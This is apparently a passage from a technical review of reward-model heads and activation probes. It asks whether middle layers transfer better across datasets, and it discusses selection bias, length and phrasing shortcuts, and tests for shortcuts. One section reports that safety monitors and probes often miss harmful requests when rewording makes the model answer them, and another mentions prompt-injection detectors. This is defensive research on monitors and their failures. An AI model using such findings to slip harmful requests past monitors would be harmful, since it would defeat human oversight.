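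The choice of layer probably also matters less when the training set is large and varied, as the comparison of harm detectors suggested. A head trained on few examples needs a layer where the relevant direction stands out, but with a large and varied set, the head may learn that direction even where other information obscures it.

A layer sweep over saved hidden states takes so little compute that there is no reason to skip it. It has to be repeated for each new backbone, because the layers that worked best in *JudgeBreak* did not carry over across model architectures.

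## Testing whether middle layers transfer better across datasets

*JudgeBreak*'s probes gained from a good choice of layer, but they very likely had labels from every setting in the benchmark. A reward model, by contrast, usually trains on pairs from a few datasets and then has to score answers to other prompts, often from an assistant that didn't exist when people labeled the data. A separate test is needed to find out whether a middle layer helps under those conditions.

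### What the claim says

The claim is that, with the same backbone, type of head and training data, a head on a middle layer loses less accuracy on an unseen dataset than a head on the final layer. If A is the training dataset and C is the unseen one, then:

loss = accuracy on held-out pairs from A − accuracy on C

A head can be more accurate on C without losing less, as these invented numbers show:

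| Head | Held-out pairs from A | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Middle layer of one model | 75% | 67% | 8 points |
| Middle layer of another model | 68% | 64% | 4 points |

Suppose that the final layers of both models score as in the first row. Either middle layer would then make a better reward model for C, but the one that scores 75% on A is simply better everywhere. Only the one that scores 68% on A transfers better. The quantity that separates these cases is the change in the gap between the layers:

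transfer advantage = (middle − final, on C) − (middle − final, on A)

It is 5 − 5 = 0 in the first model and 2 − (−2) = 4 in the second.

Label noise can distort this comparison because it shrinks the gaps between layers. If C is noisier than A, the middle layer will appear to have lost part of its advantage. Someone who only wants to pick a layer can rely on the gap on C alone.

### Train on A, choose on B, test on C

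The test needs three datasets, A, B and C, from different sources. The researcher fits a head at every layer on A, uses B to choose a layer, and compares that layer with the final one on C. A held-out part of A cannot replace B, because it contains the same shortcuts as the training pairs and would favor layers where those shortcuts are easy to read.

The final layer should be tuned as carefully as the others. Each layer should get the penalty strength that works best for it on B, since a penalty tuned for a middle layer could make the final one perform worse. The final hidden state can also be taken before or after the model's last normalization, and both versions are worth trying on B. The researcher should choose a layer before looking at C and keep that choice even if another layer does better there.

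The datasets must not share examples. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in one benchmark overlapped with a public training set. Models fine-tuned on that set were right on 80% of the overlapping pairs, compared with 60–64% for models that had not been trained on them. On the remaining pairs, the fine-tuned models did no better than the others.

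*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies most of this procedure to text, but it compares training methods for reward models rather than layers. It fits a linear probe to human preferences in the HelpSteer3 dataset, then tests the probe unchanged on Anthropic's helpfulness data and on UltraFeedback. The best training method improved the probe's accuracy over the simplest one by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic's data and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. An advantage can survive on one new dataset and nearly vanish on another, so a single C is not enough. With four or five datasets, the researcher can rotate the roles so that each dataset serves as C once.

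The error of the gap depends on how often the two heads disagree. Suppose that C has 1,000 pairs, that only the middle-layer head is right on 90 of them, and that only the final-layer head is right on 60. The gap is 30 pairs, or 3 points. Its standard error is:

√(90 + 60 − 30²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 1.2 points

The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. If both heads are about 70% accurate and the researcher treats their accuracies as independent, the interval runs from −1 to 7 and the result looks inconclusive. At this rate of disagreement, a study needs about 3,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points. The HH-RLHF test set is large enough, but many reward benchmarks are not, especially when split by category.

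### How picking the best layer inflates the gap

Without a separate B, the researcher would test every layer on C and report the best one. With 500 test pairs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of each layer's accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. If all 32 layers were equally good and their measurements were independent, the highest would be on average 2.07 standard errors, or about 4 points, above the true accuracy. The final layer's accuracy has no such bias because the researcher doesn't choose that layer by its score, so the "best" layer would appear about 4 points better than the final layer.

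In practice, layers tend to get the same test pairs wrong, so their accuracies are correlated. If every pair of layers had a correlation of ρ, the bias would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 2 points, which is still as large as many of the gaps studies report.

Choosing the layer on B removes this bias from the result on C. But if B is small, the chosen layer may be mediocre, and the result on C will then understate how well a middle layer can do. Averaging each layer's accuracy with its neighbors' before choosing makes this less likely.

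A researcher can also avoid the choice by fixing a depth in advance. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted linear classifiers for 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. Choosing each model's best layer by test accuracy gave an "oracle" gain of roughly 1.1 points over the final layer. Using a relative depth of 0.6 in every model changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, with an average gain of 0.5. Some of the difference between the two gains is real, since the best depth varies between models, but a researcher who must choose a layer beforehand should expect a gain closer to 0.5 points.

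A larger gain came from a different point inside the layer. At the same depth, classifiers using the normalized hidden state that enters the MLP were 2.0 to 3.5 points more accurate than those using the final layer's unnormalized output. Normalization alone is unlikely to explain this, because in eight of the nine models no position inside the last layer gained more than the best unnormalized layer. One possible reason for the gain is that the classifiers used hidden states averaged over a text's tokens, and normalizing first stops a few tokens with very large hidden states from dominating the average. A reward head that uses only the last token might benefit less.

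### Why a middle layer might transfer better

Skean and colleagues found much larger gains, of 2% to 16%, on text-embedding tasks. This may be partly because grouping and ranking tasks typically compare hidden states directly, without a fitted classifier that could ignore irrelevant directions. A reward head is fitted, so the smaller gains in classification are probably the better guide for reward models.

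Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialized in the model's training task. In a model that generates text, the final hidden state has to determine the next token, and information that doesn't help with this may become hard to read. They also propose that middle layers discard noise, which they measure by how evenly the hidden states of a text's tokens are spread over different directions:

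entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along direction i. An even split between two directions gives an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. In Pythia, a family of text-generating models, entropy dips in the middle layers. In Pythia-410M, entropy and similar measures correlate with task scores across layers. This is weak evidence that entropy affects the scores, because any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate.

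They found the same dip in a vision model trained to predict the next patch of an image, but in four vision models trained in other ways, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. They concluded that training to predict what comes next is the main cause of the dip.

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, dispute this. They point out that Skean and colleagues tested the vision models only on ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data. They probed an image classifier with 86 million parameters on 11 datasets and found that its last layers did worse the more a dataset seemed to differ from the training images. When they fine-tuned the model on each dataset first, the last layer was always best. They concluded that distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on, harms the last layers most.

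These two explanations lead to different predictions for reward heads. If the final layer is merely specialized in predicting tokens, a middle layer should outperform it by about as much on held-out pairs from A as on C. If the final layer is more sensitive to distribution shift, the middle layer's advantage should be larger on C than on A. The claim that middle layers transfer better requires this second result.

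Most of the vision results can't distinguish between these, because the classifier was trained and tested on the same dataset and the shift was between the backbone's training data and the task. In one experiment from their larger study, however, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on versions with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast. As the damage became more severe, the best layer moved earlier and its gain over the final layer increased.

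The increase in the gain is partly automatic, because a model with 99% accuracy on clean images can gain at most one percentage point. The same ceiling inflates the reported correlation of 0.87 between a dataset's difficulty and the gain from the best position. The ceiling does not explain why the best depth moved earlier, so that shift is better evidence for the claim, although the best depth was chosen using the test images.

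*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports a related result for photographs of faces. Hidden states in intermediate layers changed less than those in the second-to-last layer when the test images came from underrepresented groups. Classifiers on intermediate layers also did better when there were few labels from the new distribution. Stability alone would not be an advantage, since a layer that gave every image the same hidden state would be stable but could not help a classifier tell images apart.

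None of these experiments tests a fully trained reward model on new data. Fine-tuning made the last layer best on the dataset used for fine-tuning, but that is weak evidence about which layer of the fine-tuned model would do best on a third dataset.

### The closest test so far

Li and colleagues come closest to testing the claim on a reward head. Their experiment follows the A, B, C design but involves images as well as text. Their backbones are four frozen Qwen3-VL models, which accept both and have 2 to 32 billion parameters. The head is one weight vector applied to the hidden state averaged over the answer's tokens.

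In the training data, A, the chosen answer is a caption that a person wrote for an image, and the rejected answer is usually an altered version of that caption. The data contain no human preferences. Some alterations change a detail, such as turning a red fence blue, while others shuffle the sentences or attach the end of another caption. During training, the head compares each original with eight altered captions, one of which is an altered version of that original.

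Human labels enter only through B, the benchmark Multimodal RewardBench, which Li and colleagues used to choose the layer. They made no choices using two other benchmarks, VL-RewardBench and MMRB2, which serve as C.

The best layer was never the last one:

| Backbone | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 4 below the top | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 6 below the top | 0.83 |
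| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 12 below the top | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64 | 12 below the top | 0.81 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 40 | 12 below the top | 0.70 |

These are late layers, so they support moving the head down from the top, but not as far as the middle layers that Galatolo and Beloucif recommend for text.

Li and colleagues report that the chosen layer beat the last layer at every size of Qwen3-VL on all three benchmarks. They give detailed figures for the 4-billion-parameter version and for GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the row for VL-RewardBench's other pairs is calculated from the totals.

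| Test | Last layer | Chosen layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, benchmark used to choose the layer (five categories) | 57.5 | 63.3 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-RewardBench | 65.9 | 68.0 | +2.1 |
| – of which pairs about hallucination (749) | 70.0 | 77.4 | +7.4 |
| – of which all other pairs (498) | about 60 | about 54 | about −6 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, benchmark used to choose the layer (all categories) | 62.8 | 69.2 | +6.4 |
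| GLM-4.1V-9B, VL-RewardBench | 59.8 | 60.2 | +0.4 |

The headline gain of 5.8 points was measured on the same benchmark used to select the layer. On VL-RewardBench, the gain falls to 2.1 points in Qwen and 0.4 in GLM, where it amounts to about five of 1,247 pairs. Lucky selection explains only a small part of this drop. It should have added no more than a point or two, because the selection benchmark has 4,711 pairs and accuracy was similar across several neighboring layers. The chosen layer probably suits that benchmark better than it suits VL-RewardBench.

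The two halves of VL-RewardBench suggest why. The chosen layer leads by 7.4 points on pairs about hallucination, which test whether an answer describes the image correctly. This is close to what the altered captions teach. The last layer leads by about 6 points on the other pairs, which cover general questions and reasoning. So in this model, the lower layer helped on new pairs that resemble the training data and hurt on those that don't, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. The evidence comes from one training run, and the 6-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points if we treat the two accuracies as independent. The pattern would be easy to check in the other model sizes, since Li and colleagues have already trained heads on both layers.

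Changing the training data produced a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues trained two heads on altered captions, one on changes that another image model could easily detect and the other on changes it couldn't. The two heads were almost equally accurate on the selection benchmark (60.3% and 59.7%), but on VL-RewardBench the first was 6.4 points better on hallucination and 6.6 points worse on reasoning. If one selection benchmark cannot distinguish these heads, it may also fail to distinguish two layers that generalize differently.

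#### A length shortcut in the benchmark

When heads use answer length as a shortcut, the result can look like a difference between backbones. On the selection benchmark's safety and bias pairs, the 2-billion-parameter model's head was right 99.8% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model's head only 18.7%, although both learned from the same kind of data. In repeated runs of the layer sweep, the smaller model's scores fell as answers got longer (correlation −0.57), while the larger model's scores rose (+0.44). The shorter answer must therefore be the right one in most of these pairs.

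Li and colleagues had tried to prevent this. In two thirds of their training pairs, both captions are the same length, and altered captions are only about 5% shorter overall. However, the loss doesn't force the head to ignore length, and even this small difference may have been enough for it to learn a preference based on length. They therefore leave the category out when they compare heads. Including it makes the smaller model appear better (70.8% to 65.9%), but the larger model scores higher on the five categories they do compare (65.8% to 60.2%).

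The GLM figure of +6.4 still includes this category, so some of the gain could come from length. A comparison of layers should report the correlation between score and length at each layer, because a layer can outperform others simply because its correlation has the sign that the benchmark favors.

#### Benchmark accuracy and Best-of-N

Higher benchmark accuracy did not make the heads better at choosing among a model's own answers. Li and colleagues used them for Best-of-N sampling with 16 candidates. For image captions, the heads trained on altered captions did no better than the model's single most likely caption. On two sets of questions about images, majority voting was 1.4 to 3.8 points more accurate than the head. On questions where the model's most common answer was often wrong, the heads beat majority voting by 7 to 11 points, but the head with lower benchmark accuracy helped more.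 Choosing the answer with the highest probability under the untrained model worked about as well.

They then trained a head on the model's own answers, which automatic checks had marked as right or wrong. As a result, the rate of captions that mention objects not in the picture fell by 5.1 points. On VL-RewardBench, the same head was only 61.5% accurate, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for heads trained on altered captions.

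These experiments compare training data and backbones, not layers, but they still matter for the choice of C. A layer's advantage on benchmark pairs, which usually contrast answers from several models, may not carry over to 16 similar answers from one model. At least one test set should therefore consist of answers from the assistant that the reward model will train.

#### Layer sweeps that mislead

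To find the best layer, Li and colleagues trained quick heads on saved hidden states, but they warn that such sweeps can mislead. In the sweep, reading the last token looked better than averaging over tokens for three of the four backbones. In the one full training run that compared the two, reading the last token was 7.5 points worse. The quick heads' accuracy also differed from the final heads' by several points, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. This is less of a problem when the head in the sweep is also the final head, as with a logistic regression on saved states. If the final training differs from the sweep, researchers should run it in full for the sweep's best few layers and for the last layer.

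### Harmful requests from an unseen benchmark

For harm in text, *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested transfer on a larger scale, with nine chat models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. The probes read the last token of a request to predict whether the request is harmful, so they do not judge answers. In each round, Sim and Park trained the probes on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. They chose the best single layer using only the six training benchmarks, to avoid selection bias in the test.

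The table compares these results with an ordinary test, in which all seven benchmarks contributed training data. The figures are AUROC, averaged over models.

| Detector | Ordinary test | Unseen benchmark | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.099 |
| Linear probes on all layers, combined | 0.954 | 0.889 | 0.065 |
| Differences in means on all layers, combined | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0.022 |
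| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.057 |

Geometry-Lite uses three measures of how far each layer's hidden state lies on the harmful or safe side, then summarizes these distances across all layers in 39 numbers.

On unseen benchmarks, combining layers raised average AUROC from 0.842 to 0.889 with the same kind of linear probe. The gain was 0.130 on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, and averaged 0.033 on the other six benchmarks. A layer that looks best on the training benchmarks can perform badly elsewhere, and using several layers reduces this risk somewhat. In Qwen3-1.7B, the chosen layer reached only 0.600 on WildJailbreak, while the combined probes reached 0.905.

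However, Sim and Park do not report the final layer's results on unseen benchmarks, so their experiment cannot test whether middle layers transfer better. They compare the final layer with the best single layer only when all seven benchmarks were in the training data. The best single layer scored slightly higher there, 0.941 to 0.933. On the three hardest benchmarks, it scored 0.868 to the final layer's 0.859. This lead came mainly from the Gemma models, where it was 0.02 to 0.03, while the final layer was better in two of the three Llama models. Adding the missing comparison would take one more probe per round.

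Poor transfer may explain only part of the drop in the table. The ordinary test pools seven benchmarks, and if some contain a higher share of harmful requests than others, a probe can gain accuracy by recognizing which benchmark a request comes from. That doesn't help within a single benchmark. A fairer baseline would train the probe on all seven and measure AUROC within each one.

The type of head affected the drop as much as the number of layers did. Differences in means were clearly worse than fitted probes in the ordinary test but equally good on unseen benchmarks. Sim and Park also measured how far apart the harmful and safe groups were in late layers, relative to the spread within each group. The separation on an unseen benchmark was 43% of that on the training data with fitted probes, and 119% with differences in means.

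The 43% overstates the effect of new data, because a fitted probe separates its own training examples unusually well even without any shift. The AUROC drops of 0.065 and 0.022 don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. Since a preference head approaches a difference in means as the penalty grows, this is a reason to choose the penalty on B as well. Choosing it on held-out pairs from A would tend to give a weaker penalty than new data requires.

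### Transfer across layers and models

Researchers also use "transfer" to mean moving a head to another layer or model. Results from one kind of transfer test don't predict results from another.

| Transfer across | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Backbone, layer and head | The texts and their labels |
| Layers | Backbone and head | The layer that the head reads |
| Models | The labeled task and the trained head | The backbone, with a fitted map between the two |

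Nadaf's reward lens and the probes that Gilg and colleagues moved between layers test transfer across layers. In these tests, a head can fail because the format changes between layers, regardless of the dataset.

One result on transfer across models favors the last layer. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B for five properties of a text, including toxicity, jailbreaking and sentiment. To use the probes on another model, they ran the same unlabeled texts through both models and fitted a linear map from the second model's hidden states to the directions the probes use. The table shows the average AUROC for the five properties, with the range over four depths in the second model.

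| Layer of Qwen2.5-7B (of 28) | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.593–0.629 | 0.633–0.872 |
| 14 | 0.851–0.876 | 0.838–0.929 |
| 21 | 0.836–0.867 | 0.821–0.916 |
| 28 | 0.905–0.925 | 0.846–0.923 |

Probes from the last layer transferred best to Mistral, regardless of which Mistral layer they were applied to. For the larger Qwen model, the best result came from layer 14, but the last layer did almost as well.

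This does not contradict the claim about datasets, because the test texts came from the same collections as the training texts and only the model changed. Lee and Kondor's theory suggests why the last layer might have an advantage in transfer between models. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models give identical scores to every possible next token, their final hidden states differ only by a linear map and a constant shift. Qwen and Mistral are not identical, but both learned to predict text, so their last layers must contain much of the same information in a form that a linear function can read, while their middle layers have no similar constraint.

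The last layer's probes may also have been better to begin with. Lee and Kondor do not report the probes' accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B itself by layer, so the table's results reflect both how good each probe is and how well it transfers. Dividing each result by the same probe's accuracy on its original model would separate the two.

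## Finding out why a probe fails on new data

A probe or reward head that fails on a new dataset may have learned a shortcut, such as a preference for long answers. Testing on held-out pairs from the training dataset can't reveal this, because the shortcut works there too. The drop in accuracy on the new dataset also doesn't show whether the layer, the head or the training data caused the failure.

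### A worked example with length

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, an answer's length in hundreds of words and its quality. People always prefer the better answer, but in both training pairs the better answer also happens to be longer. We fit a linear probe with weights w to the difference in hidden states within each pair, adding a penalty of half the squared norm of w. This gives w ≈ (0.62, 0.25).

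| Pair | Δ (length, quality) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (4, 1) | 2.72 |
| Training 2 | (2, 1) | 1.48 |
| Test 1 | (1, 1) | 0.86 |
| Test 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.37 |
| Test 3 | (−3, 1) | −1.61 |

The probe ranks both training pairs correctly but only one of the three test pairs, although the quality entry alone would rank all five correctly. Length gets the larger weight because the answers differ more in length than in quality. Standardizing the entries would make the weights more equal, but the probe would still use length as long as length predicts the training labels.

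Adding two training pairs with the length difference reversed, (−4, 1) and (−2, 1), changes the fit to w ≈ (0, 1.04), and the probe then ranks every test pair correctly. Adding more pairs like the original ones would not help.

Real preference data are usually less extreme. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and length alone does not separate them. Small differences can still matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews work reporting that training a chatbot on human feedback dramatically amplifies a slight length skew. The sign can also change between datasets, as it did for the Qwen3-VL heads.

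### What probes for harmful requests learned

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known demonstration of shortcuts in safety probes. They trained classifiers on the last token's final hidden state in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one harmless and one harmful dataset for each classifier. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

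The table shows the results on new datasets for two of the models. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones.

| Model and harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
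| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Wang and colleagues put the drops at 15 to 99 points, though some of those on Dolly were as small as 4.

Accuracy on a dataset with only one label depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. A probe could rank harmful prompts above harmless ones and still have near-zero accuracy on HarmBench if it gave all the new prompts low scores. But in the last row, the probe flagged 10% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones, which a badly placed threshold does not fully explain. One likely reason is that both harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, while AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands, as Alpaca does. A probe that had learned to classify questions as harmful would produce this result.

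A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short word sequences was 84–100% accurate on the original datasets, and usually above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't require hidden states, although this doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts with harmless content but keep the sentence structure, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts, accuracy rose to 83–100%, so the probes were evidently responding to phrasing.

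The experiment did not test harmful content in the new phrasing. If the probes still caught those prompts, they would have learned something about content as well as phrasing; otherwise, phrasing would account for nearly everything they had learned. GPT-4o's rewording may also have made the prompts look more like Alpaca, whose instructions mostly come from a language model.

Individual words mattered as well. On XSTest's harmless requests that only sound dangerous, the probes raised false alarms 40–80% of the time.

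The models did much better than the probes when asked directly. Three of them correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% in Alpaca and Dolly. These datasets are easy, and a test on the harmless rewrites would have been more informative. Still, the models could evidently make a distinction that the probes had not learned from the models' hidden states.

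### How far better prompting restores accuracy

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make probes more reliable by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input. The probe reads the last token of the instruction. They used 13 datasets and three models, and always tested the probe on a dataset it had not been trained on.

The table averages the results over the nine datasets with harmful prompts. One version of the instruction names the classes "malicious" and "benign", while the other uses only the letters A and B. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags when it also flags 1% of harmless ones.

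| Measure and model | No instruction | Classes A and B | Named classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AUROC, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AUROC, Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Recall, Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Recall, Gemma-4-12B | 18% | 35% | 42% |

The instruction raises AUROC by up to 4 points, and the meaningless labels work about as well as the real ones. But the probes already reached 0.90–0.94 without the instruction, so other differences must explain most of the contrast with the near-zero accuracies in the earlier study. David and Fomin trained on many datasets instead of two, and AUROC, unlike accuracy, does not depend on a threshold. When they fixed a strict threshold, the probes still missed about half or more of the harmful prompts.

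David and Fomin argue that the A/B result rules out trigger words as the source of the improvement, because the instruction used there contains no words associated with attacks. They are right about the improvement, but the probe can still pick up trigger words from the request itself. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect real harmfulness.

In Gemma, the instruction also helped the harm direction transfer between datasets. Without it, the directions that David and Fomin computed from different sources of harmful prompts were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. With a classification instruction, the cosine was 0.90. Directions computed from all but one source then separated the remaining source's harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.93, compared with 0.74 without the instruction. An irrelevant sentence gave a similar AUROC, so part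 of the benefit may come from reading a token after the user's message. In Llama and Qwen, the directions transferred well without any added text.

### Why another layer does not remove the confound

In the harmful-request datasets, phrasing was correlated with harm. A feature that correlates with the intended label in this way is called a confound. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested whether choosing the right layer lets a probe avoid a confound. The probes were for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained such probes to separate benchmark questions from real chat messages, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as multiple choice.

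Devbunova separated the effects of context and format by varying them independently. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote chat messages in benchmark format, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as casually written test prompts. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the original benchmark and chat prompts, which ruled out length as an explanation. The table shows how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B labeled each kind of prompt as an evaluation. The correct values are 0% for the chat messages and 100% for the dialogue lines.

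| Layer (from 0) | Usual training: chat in benchmark format | Usual training: casual test material | Crossed training: chat in benchmark format | Crossed training: casual test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 98.6% |
| 16 | 94.3% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 99.1% |
| 24 | 94.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 100.0% |
| 31 | 94.6% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 99.5% |

At every layer, the probe's output depended on the format when it was trained on the usual data, but not when the training data included all four combinations. The choice of layer made almost no difference to the results, whereas changing the training data shifted them by nearly 90 points.

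Even with one confound removed, the crossed probe may have learned another shortcut. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognize those sources. It also labeled every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although both are benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues compared layers as well. Their probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval had the following accuracy on AdvBench:

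| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

The middle layer was slightly better in two models and clearly worse in the third. All nine accuracies were below 50%, so no choice of layer made up for the training data.

Training the probe on a different layer can still reduce errors on new data. Suppose that in the length example, quality differs by 3 instead of 1 at another layer. The fit there gives w ≈ (0.40, 0.45), and all three test pairs get positive scores. But the probe still uses length, and it would fail on a pair whose better answer was 400 words shorter. Probes at both layers are 100% accurate on the training pairs, so finding out which is better requires a dataset without the shortcut.

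David and Fomin's results suggest that such a benefit is real but modest. For probes that combine information from all tokens, they report results for two layers per model and four ways of combining tokens. Without an added instruction, the earlier layer had the higher AUROC on unseen datasets in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 1.6 points on average. With the named classes, it led by 0.7 points on average. In Llama, the two layers were 27 and 31 of 32, so this supports moving down from the top layers but provides little evidence about the middle ones.

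### Monitors and refusals

A shortcut is especially harmful when a safety monitor and the model it protects both rely on it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compares how well monitors detect harmful requests that a model refuses and those it answers. The study used 647 requests, each in three wordings with the same intent, and set every monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows results for the wording that Gemma-4-31B answered most often (340 of the 647 requests).

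| Monitor | Caught, if the model refuses | Caught, if the model answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe on Gemma | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe on Gemma | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard on Gemma | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

The first four monitors read only the text, while the other three read Gemma's hidden states. Access to the hidden states did not close the gap. Those three monitors still had AUROCs of 0.83–0.92, so a monitor can rank requests well on average and still fail on the ones that matter most.

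Karne also compared different wordings of the same request, because the answered requests could be milder than the refused ones. Gemma refused 344 requests in one wording and answered them in another. From the refused wording to the answered one, the score along the harm direction fell by 3.8 standard deviations of the scores for ordinary prompts, and the score along the refusal direction fell by 5.7.

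These results limit what can be concluded from Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm and refusal separately. Two separate directions can still respond to the same thing, as these do to wording. The results don't affect the evidence from adding each direction or from models altered to stop refusing. However, the harm signal does not necessarily stay strong whenever refusal fails. Some of it does remain, since half of the answered requests scored above a threshold that only 10% of ordinary prompts exceeded.

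The drop in the harm reading also doesn't prove that Gemma judged the requests less harmful. Karne computed the harm direction from typical harmful and harmless prompts, which probably differ in wording too, so the direction may partly measure wording.

As in Devbunova's experiment, the remedy was to include each style under both labels. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98% of the held-out harmful requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, but it also began to flag 16% of harmless requests in a similar style. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings lowered these false alarms to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the answered harmful requests.

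Guard models can also wrongly classify text as safe because it is worded like a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces this error to training data in which refusals are almost always labeled "unharmful".

### Tests for a shortcut

The following five tests help identify why a reward head fails on new data. They are easiest to interpret in this order because the early ones show whether there is a shortcut to look for.

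#### Matched pairs

The researcher selects or writes pairs in which the two answers are alike in the suspected feature. To check for length, the researcher tests the trained head on pairs whose two answers are equally long. If accuracy falls to 50%, the head depended on length or on something closely tied to it. If accuracy barely changes, length isn't the explanation, but another shortcut still could be.

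If the head will also act as a filter, the comparison should cover thresholds as well as rankings. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. A standard probe separated attacks from otherwise identical clean texts with an AUROC of 0.87–0.90, but at its default threshold it flagged 70–80% of the clean texts.

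Matched pairs can also serve as training data, though they may require many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets of pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pairs true and false statements that differ only in the answer, such as which military branch a person served in. With a million labels, the error (one minus AUROC) of a probe that reads all layers fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. The hidden states therefore contain information that a probe can learn to read from such pairs.

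The smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while the largest needed about 240. So a probe trained on a few hundred matched pairs from a small model may fail because it has too little data.

#### A surface-feature baseline

Next, the researcher trains a simple baseline classifier on length, word counts or character sequences, using the same training and test data as the head. If the baseline does as well as the head, there is no evidence that the head uses anything deeper than surface features, although the two may rely on different features. If the head does better, it must use something the baseline lacks.

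How much a probe outperforms a text classifier can depend on the test set. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, where the same alarming words appear in harmful and harmless prompts. On types of prompt absent from training, the probes for four models reached an AUROC of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier and 0.51 for length alone. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes reached 0.67–0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. The probes also flagged as harmful 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless.

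A baseline is most informative on inputs whose surface features suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were 12 to 23 points more accurate than a classifier that counts words.

#### Whole datasets held out

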